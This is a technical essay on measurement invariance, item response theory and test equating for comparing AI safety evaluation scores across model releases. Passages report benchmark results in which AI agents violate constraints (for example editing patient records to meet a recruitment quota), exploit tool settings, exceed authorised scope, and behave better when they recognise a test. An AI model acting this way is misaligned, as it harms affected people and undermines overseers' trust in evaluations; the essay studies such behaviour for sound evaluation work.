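The claim is also very narrow, because it covers only the 400 prompts. Suppose the developer puts a filter in front of the old model that recognises those prompts and refuses them. The score rises to 100% and the claim is true, but every other harmful request gets the same answer as before. People read a safety report to learn how the model responds to harmful requests in general.

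If the developer draws the prompts at random from the requests that users send, it can claim more without assuming an underlying trait. The share of safe responses then estimates the share over all such requests, as in an opinion poll. This works only if the sampled requests are typical of the unsampled ones for both versions. Training the newer version on the 400 prompts breaks that condition, because it then treats them differently from unsampled requests. Drawing a fresh sample for each release restores the condition, but then the set of prompts is no longer fixed.

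Sühr and colleagues accept that a leaderboard can rank models usefully without measuring anything. They cite experiments in which researchers rebuilt well-known image-recognition test sets and found that models kept their order although their accuracy changed. But they add that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. A new release is usually trained on different data from its predecessor, so the case for relying on rankings is weakest when developers compare successive versions, the comparison they make most often.

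### One release is one respondent

An examination board tests a mathematics paper for invariance between boys and girls by giving it to thousands of each, estimating the item parameters separately for the two groups, and comparing the estimates. This method does not work for two versions of a model, because each version supplies only one row of the response matrix, and a group's item parameters cannot be estimated from one respondent.

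Even if an evaluator asks each of the 400 questions enough times to know the probability of a safe response almost exactly, the answers from a single version cannot test the Rasch model or determine the trait level θ. The evaluator has 400 probabilities for each version, while the model has 400 difficulties plus θ. The model therefore fits any set of 400 probabilities perfectly, whatever value of θ the evaluator chooses.

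Two versions together do allow a limited check. Under the Rasch model, the log-odds of a safe response to item j (the logarithm of P / (1 − P)) are θ − b_j. Between version A and version B they change by

Δ_j = (θ_B − θ_A) − (b_jB − b_jA)

If the difficulties are unchanged, the second bracket is zero and every item shifts by the same amount. Under the two-parameter model with invariance, the shift is a_j(θ_B − θ_A). If every discrimination is positive, this shift can vary in size between items but not in sign. An item that reliably gets worse while most of the suite gets better is therefore evidence against assuming both a single trait and invariance.

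In the running example, as many as 60 prompts may have turned safe and 32 unsafe, but chance could explain most of these changes. If every prompt had a 0.85 probability of a safe response in the first version and 0.92 in the second, a single pass would give about 55 changes to safe and 27 to unsafe by chance alone. The evaluator has to repeat the prompts to find out which changes are reliable.

The evaluator needs the discriminations to judge whether a shift is too large or too small, not just whether it is in the wrong direction, and these have to come from a group of respondents. Whether a model counts as an individual, a population or something else determines what an invariance test is about. Sühr and colleagues observe that the field has no consensus on this question, and they object to deciding it ad hoc.

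| Group | Population it stands for | What its variance reflects | Why its members are not independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples from one version | Answers that this version could give | Randomness in generating and serving answers | They share one set of weights |
| Training seeds | Models that the same recipe could have produced | Luck in training | They share data and method |
| Checkpoints | Stages of one training run | The progress of training | Each continues from the one before |
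| System prompts or personas | Uses of one version under different instructions | How far instructions change its behaviour | They share one set of weights |
| Fine-tuned descendants | Models that people could make from this version | The aims and data of the fine-tuners | They share an ancestor |
| Models from many developers | The market, or a leaderboard | Differences in size, data and policy | Many share base models or training data |

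### Repeated samples and ergodicity

Repeated samples are the easiest group to collect, and they are useful for measuring noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites work in which accuracy varied with computing infrastructure, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. It did so even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Noise that large would hide most of the differences between releases discussed so far.

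Repeated samples from one model are a poor substitute for a group of models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that querying the same model again may reduce the noise in its responses but adds no independent respondents. We can learn a great deal about one version from a hundred samples of it, but not how the items behave in other versions.

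Sühr and colleagues instead treated GPT-4 as a population. They gave it a 60-item Big Five personality inventory 100 times, at a temperature of 1, and analysed the answers as if they came from 100 people. They had to drop 18 items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time. The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness in a human sample of 470, and 0.25 in the GPT-4 sample. Squaring the loadings shows that the trait explained 36% of the variance in people's answers to this item and about 6% in GPT-4's.

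Sühr and colleagues conclude that the inventory does not work for GPT-4 as a population, though they grant that the population view is disputable. Their result is little evidence about whether the inventory would work across models. Item response theory assumes that responses are independent once the trait is fixed, and a single version with fixed settings has a single trait level. If each question arrived in a fresh session, the answers to different questions would therefore be uncorrelated across samples, and a factor analysis would find loadings near zero even for a test that separated models perfectly. In the GPT-4 experiment, earlier answers stayed in the conversation, so some of the correlations may come from the model keeping its later answers consistent with them.

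The same holds for a safety suite. Refusals on two harmful prompts might correlate at 0.7 across many models, because strict models refuse both and lax models refuse neither. The correlation could be zero across samples from one version, because that version is equally strict in every sample.

The psychometrician Peter Molenaar has argued since 2004 that variation between people has the same structure as variation within one person over time only if the process is *ergodic*. That requires everyone to follow the same statistical model, with the same averages, and the model to stay constant over time. Human beings rarely meet either condition. For example, people who type faster tend to make fewer errors because they are more practised, but any one typist makes more errors when they speed up.

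A language model with fixed weights meets the constancy requirement fairly easily if each session is fresh. The sameness requirement fails as soon as one model is permanently stricter than another, and without such differences the suite would have nothing to measure. Finding the same factor structure in separate samples from the old and new versions would therefore be evidence about how each version's answers fluctuate. The developer's claim is about the difference between the two versions, which neither set of samples contains.

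### Personas and human questionnaires

Researchers can create more variation in a model's answers by assigning it different personas. Much of this work comes from social scientists who want simulated survey respondents, and it includes the most direct tests of measurement invariance on language models. These tests compare models with people rather than one release with another, but they show what happens when researchers build a population out of a single model.

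The answers often look right on average, but this proves little. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages on a five-point personality scale lie near the middle (between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample). A model that always picks the same option also averages near the middle, because such inventories include items worded in the opposite direction. A safety suite whose prompts are half harmful and half benign has the same weakness, because a model scores 50% whether it refuses everything or nothing.

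Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave language models detailed information about real people and had the models answer personality questions as those people. They then compared the structure of the two sets of answers, not just their averages. One model, Gemma-4-31B-it, grouped the items into the expected five traits however much information it received. Other models often did so only after the researchers excluded some items. No comparison between people and their simulated twins reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings. The loadings were often stronger in the twins, as if the models expressed the trait more consistently than people do. Matching the distribution of the twins' answers to the human one did not fix this, and it lowered the item-level correlations with the real people's answers.

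A test of a depression questionnaire found a similar gap. In a sample of American adults, the correlations implied by a one-factor model of the eight-item PHQ-8 differed from the observed ones by an average of 0.042. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) reports average differences of 0.093 to 0.125 for twelve groups of simulated patients when the answers of four language models are pooled. When each language model was analyzed separately, the fit varied considerably between them. The simulated scores also varied too little. For DeepSeek-V3, 87% of the total scores fell between 5 and 9, and the standard deviation was 1.65, compared with 3.94 in the population.

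*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) reports a more positive result. Its simulator reproduced the human five-factor structure fairly well on items outside its training, with an average congruence of about 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match). The researchers adapted the model to accept five numerical trait values instead of a persona description, and sampled those values to match the correlations found in people. Connecting unfamiliar items to the right traits is a real achievement, but the correlations between the traits came from the human data that the researchers had put in.

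The structure of a persona population thus depends on how someone made the personas. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) adds that the same model's answers follow a different distribution when the researcher splits the questionnaire across several calls. If an evaluator wrote 200 personas for a safety suite and found invariance between two releases, the finding would apply to those 200 personas and might not hold for a different set.

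A better version of this design would use a random sample of the system prompts that businesses write when they build on a model. The sample would represent a real population, the model's deployments. The evaluator could run the suite under the same 200 system prompts with the old weights and the new, and compare the item parameters. Each system prompt makes a separate version under the definition used so far, but the 200 versions with the same weights are far from independent. If the new weights have memorised item 212, the effect will appear in all 200 deployments. That makes the drift easy to see, but all 200 observations reflect a single accident of training.

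### Seeds, checkpoints and descendants

Some developers want to make a claim about a training method rather than a particular model, for example that a new kind of safety training makes models stricter. The right group for testing that claim is a set of training runs with different seeds. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the data, so ten runs of the old method and ten of the new would show whether the methods differ by more than chance would produce. Repeating the full training of a frontier model ten times is too expensive. A developer might repeat only the safety training at the end, but then all ten runs would share the same earlier training, including any copies of the suite in its data.

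Checkpoints, the copies that a developer saves during training, require no extra training, but they are a series in time rather than a random sample, so pooling them would be misleading. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, OpenAI supplied the second variant in response to the first one's result, so it would make no sense to treat the two as random draws from a population of possible Astras.

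Fine-tuned descendants come closest to giving each release its own group of respondents. An evaluator with access to the weights could apply the same 50 small training jobs (one on medical text, one on legal text, and so on) to both the old and new versions. That gives 50 matched pairs and enough variation to estimate item parameters roughly. Most descendants would probably inherit whatever their parent had memorised, so the comparison could reveal it. However, the unmodified release that users meet is the ancestor of the group, not a typical member, and the spread of the trait depends on which 50 jobs the evaluator chose. Adding one job that strips out refusals could change the estimates considerably.

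### Models from many developers

Most published item parameters for AI benchmarks come from large pools of models by many developers, such as the 192 chat models in the eight-benchmark safety study. The variance in such a pool reflects differences between models, which the trait should describe. Evaluators can also divide the pool into real groups. For instance, they could compare models released before a suite became public with models released afterwards, and look for items that became easier.

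Such a test describes the average model in each period. It cannot show that invariance holds for the next release, which may have been trained differently from all the models tested. Sühr and colleagues give a reason to doubt invariance even between ordinary models. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model further on legal questions would raise its average score, but that would not mean its general intelligence had risen. Developers also train on particular kinds of harm, so the same objection applies to a safety suite with many items on one of those kinds.

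An evaluator with a single new release can check whether its pattern of answers is plausible under the parameters from the pool. Psychometricians call this *person fit*. If a version fails many items that nearly every model passes, and passes many that nearly every model fails, its total score probably does not mean the same thing as other models' totals. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues include person-fit statistics among their tools for detecting unannounced model changes by a provider. The check detects only changes that affect some items more than others. If every item became easier by 0.71 for the new release alone, its answers would still fit the pool's parameters perfectly, but its estimated trait level would be 0.71 too high.

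The models in a pool are also less independent than their number suggests. Sühr and colleagues note that the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive in many cases from very few pretrained models. This is the leaderboard from which Hardy and colleagues took their 4,000. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 4,000 models fall into 20 families of 200, and that the responses of two models in the same family correlate at 0.5. For estimating an average, a family of n models with correlation ρ is worth

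n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 200 and ρ = 0.5 this is about 2, so the whole pool is worth about 40. Takayama and Shimizu compute standard errors on the assumption that different models are independent, and warn that related models can violate it. Even families with no common ancestor may have learned from the same web pages or from each other's published outputs, which would reduce the number further.

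### Estimates from small pools

Forty independent models, or even 200, are few for item response theory (IRT). Jiang and colleagues studied the consequences by simulation. Using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, they generated artificial responses under three IRT models and checked how well four estimation tools recovered the true values across 18,000 conditions. The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when their abilities were not normally distributed. Safety evaluators will probably face both problems, since families of related models tend to cluster.

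*Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) reports that 50 models were too few to give usable item parameters for 100 mathematics problems, and explains how the estimates break down. If nearly every model fails an item, its difficulty estimate can grow towards infinity. If every model above the average passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the discrimination estimate has no upper limit. Safety suites often have the opposite of the first problem, because all recent models refuse the crudest requests. Those items have no finite difficulty estimate, and a developer cannot use them to tell whether anything has drifted.

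A rough calculation shows that 50 models per group are too few to reliably detect a shift in one item's difficulty, even when the estimation works as intended. If the trait levels are known, the standard error of an item's difficulty under the Rasch model is about 1 / √(N·P(1 − P)) for N independent models with the same probability P. With 50 models at P = 0.85 it is 0.40, and with 50 at P = 0.92 it is 0.52. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then about 0.65. The shift that would explain away the whole improvement in the running example was 0.71, so the evaluator could barely distinguish it from no shift on any single item. Reducing the standard error to 0.065 would take 5,000 independent models in each group, which is more than exist.

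Some methods get more information from each response than whether it was right or wrong. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) also uses which wrong option a model favours in a multiple-choice question, so it needs fewer models for calibration. Takayama and Shimizu combine right-or-wrong scores with the probability that a model assigned to the correct option. In their simulations, adding models with known probabilities improved the item parameter estimates more efficiently than adding models with only right-or-wrong scores. Most safety prompts have no list of options, but an evaluator can estimate a similar probability by sampling 50 answers and recording the share that are safe.

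The method assumes invariance, meaning that both kinds of response have the same expected value and all groups share the same item parameters. When Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two public sources, they found systematic shifts in ability between the two evaluation protocols. More precise responses do not increase the number of models.

Experiments may offer a way round the shortage of respondents. Educational testers cannot make a pupil forget a question before asking it again, but an evaluator can give the same model version an old prompt and a newly worded equivalent, each in a fresh session, as often as necessary. A difference between the responses is evidence of drift in the old wording, and detecting it does not require a population of models. Sühr and colleagues also mention work that makes models more comparable by training them all on the test task before testing.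 This is sensible for a test of knowledge, but for a safety suite the extra training would be practice in refusing harmful requests, which would change the tendency the developer set out to measure.

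## Equating designs for model releases

Examination boards rarely set the same paper two years in a row, because pupils would learn the questions. They write a new paper to the same specification and work out which marks on the two papers correspond. Testers call this matching of marks *equating* and the two papers *forms*. The standard accounts are Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan's textbook *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking* and Paul Holland and Neil Dorans's handbook chapter *Linking and Equating* (2006).

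If the average mark rises from 60 on form X of a test to 66 on form Y, the pupils may have improved or form Y may be easier. An equating design is a way of collecting data that separates these two effects. Developers face the same problem when they replace a safety suite. Equating designs also show what developers assume when they keep the old suite.

### Three designs and their counterparts for models

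In the *single-group* design, the same people take both forms. Their ability is the same each time, so a difference in the averages comes from the forms. But people are tired or practised by the second form, so testers usually give half the group form X first and the other half form Y first.

This design suits language models better than it suits people. If each suite runs in a fresh session, the order of the suites doesn't matter. An evaluator can also give new prompts to a two-year-old model. An examination board can't do the same with past pupils, because what they know has changed since they sat their exam.

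The evaluator needs to be able to run the old version, but developers retire models, and a provider can change the model behind a name without announcing it. Before giving the old model new prompts, the evaluator can rerun part of the old suite. If the model no longer reproduces its recorded score, it is probably not the same version. Downloaded weights avoid both problems, as long as the evaluator also keeps the software and settings that produced the original answers.

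In the *random-groups* design, each person takes one test form, chosen at random. The groups are equal on average but differ by chance, so the design needs large samples and makes poor use of a small pool of models. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 15 points on each suite and a correlation of 0.9 between suites. If 20 models answer suite X and 20 others answer suite Y, the standard error of the difference in averages is 15√(2/20), or 4.7 points. If 20 models answer both suites, the standard error is 15√(2(1 − 0.9)/20), or 1.5 points, for the same number of test runs.

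Randomising the prompts is more useful. A developer could write 800 prompts, split them at random into two suites of 400 and keep one suite sealed. For a version that responds safely 85% of the time, the split alone produces a gap between the two suites' scores with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. A much larger gap in a later release would suggest that the release responds differently to the used prompts than to the sealed ones.

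The third design, *common items with non-equivalent groups*, is for cohorts that differ. Last year's pupils sat form X, this year's sit form Y, and some questions, called anchor items, appear on both. Kolen and Brennan's rule of thumb is that anchors should make up at least a fifth of the test, though 30 anchors may be enough for a very long one, and that they should resemble the full test in content and difficulty.

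Suppose two suites of 400 prompts share 80 anchors, and the evaluator has sampled each prompt often enough to ignore noise. The older version scores 85% on suite X and 80% on the anchors. The newer version scores 83% on suite Y and 86% on the anchors. The newer version improved by 6 points on the anchors, so it should have scored about 91% on a suite as hard as X. It scored 83% on suite Y, so Y appears to be 8 points harder. The evaluator needs only recorded answers from the older version, so this design is the fallback when that version is no longer available.

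The result depends on the anchors working the same way in both versions. Suppose the older version is still available and also scores 85% on suite Y. The suites are then equally hard for that version, and the newer version is 2 points worse on suite Y, not 6 points better as the anchors implied. One explanation is that the anchors, which are older than the other prompts in suite Y, were in the newer version's training data. Rerunning the older version does not prove this, but it reveals a conflict that could not be seen from the anchors alone.

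### When every prompt is an anchor

If the developer keeps the suite unchanged, there are no two forms to equate. In the common-item design, the change in the total has two parts:

change in total = change between versions + change between suites

The analyst uses the anchor prompts to estimate how much of the score change comes from the model, and attributes the rest to differences between the suites. In a fixed suite, all 400 prompts are anchors, so the analyst attributes the whole change to the model. For the rise from 85% to 92%, that is all 7 percentage points.

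The zero follows from the arithmetic and would be the same even if half the prompts had leaked into the training data. A developer who reuses the suite therefore assumes invariance for all 400 items, rather than for only the 80 anchors in a design with 320 new prompts.

Rerunning the older version on the unchanged suite is still worthwhile because it removes differences in the judge, settings and sampling. But it cannot show that a prompt has become easier for the newer version alone.

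### Requirements for interchangeable scores

Holland and Dorans list five requirements for treating scores on two forms as interchangeable after conversion. The forms must measure the same construct and be equally reliable, and the conversion must satisfy symmetry, equity and population invariance.

The main metrics in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards fail the first of these, because only the GPT-6 Astra metric covers actions. A table called a *concordance* could still show which scores tend to go together, like the one admissions offices have for the SAT and the ACT, two American entrance tests. It would not show that the two metrics measure the same thing.

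Equating requires only that two suites apply the same definition of safety, which a developer can arrange even when the definition is contested. Some researchers doubt that educational methods transfer to safety at all. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) brings psychometrics and AI evaluation into one framework but leaves safety out, because the correct response depends on context and values. That dependence is a good reason not to expect equating to settle what counts as safe.

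The psychometrician Frederic Lord defined equity as the condition that it should make no difference to any test-taker which form of a test they receive. Forms that differ in reliability do not meet this condition. Suppose a developer will release a version only if it scores at least 95%, and the version's true rate of safe responses is 90%. It would pass by luck about 6% of the time on a suite of 100 prompts, but less than 0.1% of the time on a suite of 400. A developer with a weak model would therefore prefer the shorter suite, even if both had the same average difficulty. Lord also showed that imperfectly reliable forms satisfy equity exactly only if they are already equivalent and so don't need equating. In practice, testers accept an approximation.

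Symmetry means that converting a score from X to Y and back returns the original score. Ordinary regression fails this test. Suppose models average 80% on suite X and 70% on suite Y, with equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.8. For a model with 90% on X, regression predicts 70 + 0.8 × 10 = 78% on Y. For a model with 78% on Y, it predicts 80 + 0.8 × 8 = 86.4% on X, not the original 90%. Regression is a good way to estimate a missing score, but it pulls every estimate towards the average, so an outstanding release would look more ordinary after each conversion.

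Population invariance requires the conversion to be the same whichever group supplied the data. Testers check it by computing the conversion separately for groups such as boys and girls. An evaluator could do the same with models from different developers, or with models that reason at length before answering and models that don't. If the conversions differ, no single conversion table is right for both groups.

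### Replacing a suite

Suppose a developer replaces its old suite with a harder one and runs both suites on the five earlier releases it still has, P to T.

| Release | Old suite | New suite | New-suite score from the conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 53% | 53% |
| Q | 75% | 57% | 59% |
| R | 80% | 69% | 65% |
| S | 85% | 71% | 71% |
| T | 90% | 75% | 77% |
| Average | 80% | 65% | 65% |

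The simplest symmetric conversion that allows for a difference in spread matches the averages and standard deviations:

y = m_Y + (s_Y / s_X)(x − m_X)

Here x and y are scores on the old and new suites, m is an average, and s is a standard deviation. The ratio of the standard deviations is 1.2, so y = 65 + 1.2(x − 80).

The newest release scores 77% on the new suite. The developer can compare it directly with T, which scored 75% on the same prompts. The conversion is useful for a release that the developer can no longer run. Suppose one such release scored 87.5% on the old suite. That corresponds to 65 + 1.2 × 7.5 = 74% on the new suite, so the newest release appears to be 3 points better, even though its raw score is 10.5 points lower.

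The 3-point improvement is uncertain because the conversion misses R's actual score by 4 points and could miss the retired release's score by as much. Without R, the converted score falls to about 73% and the improvement grows to about 4 points.

The choice of prompts could reverse the result. If the developer selected prompts that the five earlier releases had failed, and this lowered their average by 5 points, a neutral selection would have given the retired release a converted score of 79%, 2 points above the newest release. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set has the same bias.

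A developer also has to build the conversion while the old suite still distinguishes between releases. If all five earlier releases score 99% or 100% on it, s_X is close to zero and the ratio in the formula is mostly noise.

Deleting faulty prompts also creates a new test form. In an example from Truong and colleagues, 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were faulty. After the revision, DeepSeek-R1 moved from ninth place to second among eleven models, and its score rose from 80.9% to 94.6%. Deletion alone cannot explain the whole rise, because the score would have reached only 88.7% even if the model had failed every deleted item. Some of the marking must have changed too, or one of the figures is wrong. Either way, readers cannot compare a score from the revised set with an older model's published score.

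### Nine pairs of releases on the same scenarios

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) reran older models to compare them directly with their successors. Its benchmark, ODCV-Bench, gives a model a job in a simulated workplace where honest work would miss the target. In one scenario, the model must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial. Only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. The other 25 have a laboratory value just over the limit, and the model can edit the records.

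The benchmark has 40 scenarios, each with one wording that demands the outcome and another that only mentions what depends on it. Four language models rate each run from 0 to 5 for severity, and a median rating of 3 or more counts as a violation, so lower violation rates are safer. The researchers ran current models from nine product families and their predecessors from 2025. They calculated the intervals by resampling scenarios, using the same samples for both versions.

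| Family | Versions | Violations, old | Violations, new | Change in points (95% interval) | Change in mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) | +1.01 |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) | +0.33 |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) | −0.09 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) | −0.13 |
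| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) | −0.06 |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) | −1.04 |
| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) | −0.32 |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max to 3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) | −0.31 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) | −0.52 |

The violation rate rose in four families and fell in five, but only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly more than chance. With only 40 scenarios, even Gemini's fall of nearly 12 points could be due to chance. Severity, however, fell by more than chance would explain for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini.

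The two clear increases are probably somewhat too large. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 were also judges, and the researchers excluded each judge's ratings of its own runs, so these successors had three judges while their predecessors apparently had all four. Removing a judge can change the verdict when the four are evenly split. Ratings of 0, 0, 3 and 3 have a median of 1.5, which counts as safe, but without one of the zeros the median is 3, which counts as a violation. The researchers report that the exclusion changed three GPT-5.5 runs and three Grok 4.20 runs from safe to unsafe. With all four judges throughout, the increases would be about 11 points for GPT and 19 for Grok. Grok's increase would still be large, but GPT's would be much closer to what chance could produce.

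The researchers say that the benchmark supports regression testing between versions of a product, but not estimates of how often incidents happen in deployment. They also list assumptions behind their scores, for example that the scenarios are a meaningful sample and that the judges can recognise intentional violations, but they omit the assumption that a scenario tests the same property in both versions.

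A newer model can break the rules more often than its predecessor without being more willing to cheat, because it may notice more opportunities. The researchers' own comparison of two versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss supports this possibility. In 10 of 80 runs, the 20-billion-parameter version was safe and the 120-billion-parameter version was not; the reverse happened in 4. The researchers attribute such failures to deeper investigation. The larger model read the source code of its tools and found settings to exploit, while the smaller one ran the tools as they were and accepted the result. A model may therefore pass a scenario either because it is honest or because it never notices the opportunity to cheat. Grok 4.20 still broke the rules more often than Grok 4.1 in these scenarios, which is useful information for a company choosing between the two.

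### Comparisons in recent system cards

OpenAI follows the single-group design when it publishes new scores for older models, and it has also given an older model entirely new items. *GPT-6 Astra*, published for the launch of what was then OpenAI's newest model, describes an evaluation informed by "the Hugging Face incident" (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models). The evaluation tests whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

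Both models were given the same new test, so their scores can be compared without conversion. The test conditions must also match, but in the sentence that gives the figures, "without production safeguards" describes only Sol. The choice of scenario may also favour Astra if the incident exposed a weakness of earlier models that OpenAI then trained against. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised it to clarify how its evaluation with planted temptations relates to the incident and to training, and which alignment evaluations it had constructed after training. Knowing which evaluations came after training is useful because a model cannot have memorised a test that did not exist when its training ended.

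OpenAI also runs regression tests with jailbreaks from previous testing periods and adds new rounds of automated attacks, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. The old jailbreaks cover only known vulnerabilities, and the new attacks give some idea of how many others remain.

The card for GPT-6.2 compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra and reports similar results on most alignment evaluations. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disputes the reassuring interpretation. He expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so that similar scores "indicate we are losing ground". The card offers some support for this view, as it reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises evaluations. Mowshowitz is in effect claiming that invariance fails in a particular direction. If recognising a test makes a model behave better on it, equal scores hide a decline,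 but they cannot show its size.

Anthropic updated its multi-turn evaluations to keep up with new threats, and its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's performance is comparable overall to that of Sonnet 4.6. For the updated evaluations, this comparison is sound if Anthropic also ran Sonnet 4.6 on them. If it used the older model's published scores, it compared scores from two different forms without converting them to a common scale.

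The choice of configuration also matters for the company's newest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Comparing Mythos 5.2 with Fable 5.1 would therefore mix changes in the model with changes in the safeguards. SecureBio avoided this by comparing the two Astra releases with classifiers off, although it used pre-release checkpoints rather than the models users received.

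Some of Anthropic's evaluations involve people, who, unlike a model, cannot repeat a test with no memory of the first attempt. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from a biology exercise in which expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic could attribute this increase to the model only if the teams, tasks and graders were comparable on both occasions. If the same experts took part twice, they had practice, and if different experts took part, the groups may not have been equivalent. Equating designs for human test-takers are meant to solve these problems.

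### METR's change of tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, uses another way to keep a scale while the tasks change. It measures capability, not safety. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of human expert work, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. In the notation used so far, the curve that METR fits is roughly

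P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the time that a human expert needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This resembles the two-parameter model, except that the difficulty of a task comes from people and not from the models' responses. METR can therefore add tasks without needing the same models or the same items to connect the old set with the new.

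METR has published two series of time-horizon estimates. Time Horizon 1.0 covers models from 2019 to November 2025, and Time Horizon 1.1 uses the same method with a larger set of tasks. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and that its estimate of the rate of progress rose. METR keeps the two series separate on its website, so readers can compare models within a series without relying on a conversion between the two. Comparing an old model's horizon from 1.0 with a new model's from 1.1 would mix the effect of changing the tasks with the difference between the models.

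Estimates can also change when the models and tasks stay the same. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical analysis that had affected its measurements. An evaluator that stores the result of every run can apply such a correction to old models, including those nobody can run any more.

The method still depends on a form of invariance, because it assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for every model to the same degree. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) considers letting a task's difficulty for models differ from the time it takes people, and describes the effect as unclear but relatively unlikely to move the estimates outside their existing confidence intervals. The scale also has an upper limit, as METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

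Safety evaluators have no obvious equivalent of human completion time, which measures the difficulty of a programming task independently of the model being tested. The natural counterpart for a jailbreak would be the time an expert needs to get a harmful answer, but that time depends on the model under attack. Evaluators therefore have to link two prompt suites through models that answer both or prompts that appear in both.

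## Putting releases on one scale with item response theory

Item response theory makes this link through item parameters rather than total scores. Once evaluators have estimated each item's difficulty, they can estimate a version's θ from its answers to any selection of those items. A version that passes 80% of a hard selection can then rank above one that passes 90% of an easy selection. But each separate analysis produces its own θ scale, so evaluators have to connect the scales before comparing releases across them.

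### A scale with no natural zero or unit

In the two-parameter model, P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)). Pick any positive number A and any number B. Replace every trait level θ with Aθ + B, every difficulty b with Ab + B, and every discrimination a with a/A. The quantity inside σ becomes

(a/A) × [(Aθ + B) − (Ab + B)] = (a/A) × A(θ − b) = a(θ − b)

Every probability stays the same, so no data can show which set of numbers is right. Temperature scales also differ in unit and zero point, so 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit can describe the same room. The Rasch model sets every discrimination to 1, which fixes the unit (A = 1) and leaves only the zero point to be chosen.

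Software usually sets the scale by giving the models in the pool an average θ of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the zero point depends on the pool. Suppose an evaluator calibrates a suite on the models of 2025 and again on the models of 2026. If the 2026 models are stricter on average, a version whose weights haven't changed gets a lower θ in the second calibration.

If the items work the same way in both calibrations, the two sets of numbers can differ only by a replacement of this kind:

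θ(old) = Aθ(new) + B

b(old) = A·b(new) + B

The second equation makes it possible to find A and B, because each anchor item has an estimated difficulty on both scales. (Versions that belong to both pools could serve the same purpose through the first equation.)

### From anchor difficulties to A and B

The *mean-sigma* method matches the averages and standard deviations of the anchor difficulties. With m for the average and s for the standard deviation,

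A = s(old) / s(new) and B = m(old) − A × m(new)

Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the old calibration and −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 in the new one. The spacing is the same, so A = 1. The averages are 0 and −0.5, so B = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. A new release with an estimate of 0.8 on the new scale is at 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 on the old one. If its predecessor was at 1.0 on the old scale, the estimate rose by 0.3, although comparing 0.8 with 1.0 directly would have suggested a decline.

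The value of B also implies that the average model in the new pool is 0.5 above the average in the old pool. This assumes that the anchors did not all become 0.5 easier, which cannot be tested from the difficulties alone.

A single bad anchor can cause a large error. Suppose the third anchor leaked into the new models' training data, so that its new difficulty is −0.5 instead of 0.5. The mean-sigma formulas now give A = 1.73 and B = 1.44, and the release at 0.8 moves to 2.83 instead of 1.3. Holding A at 1, as in the Rasch model, reduces the error. The three anchors then give shifts of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the average shift puts the release at 1.63. The median shift is still 0.5, which gives the correct 1.3.

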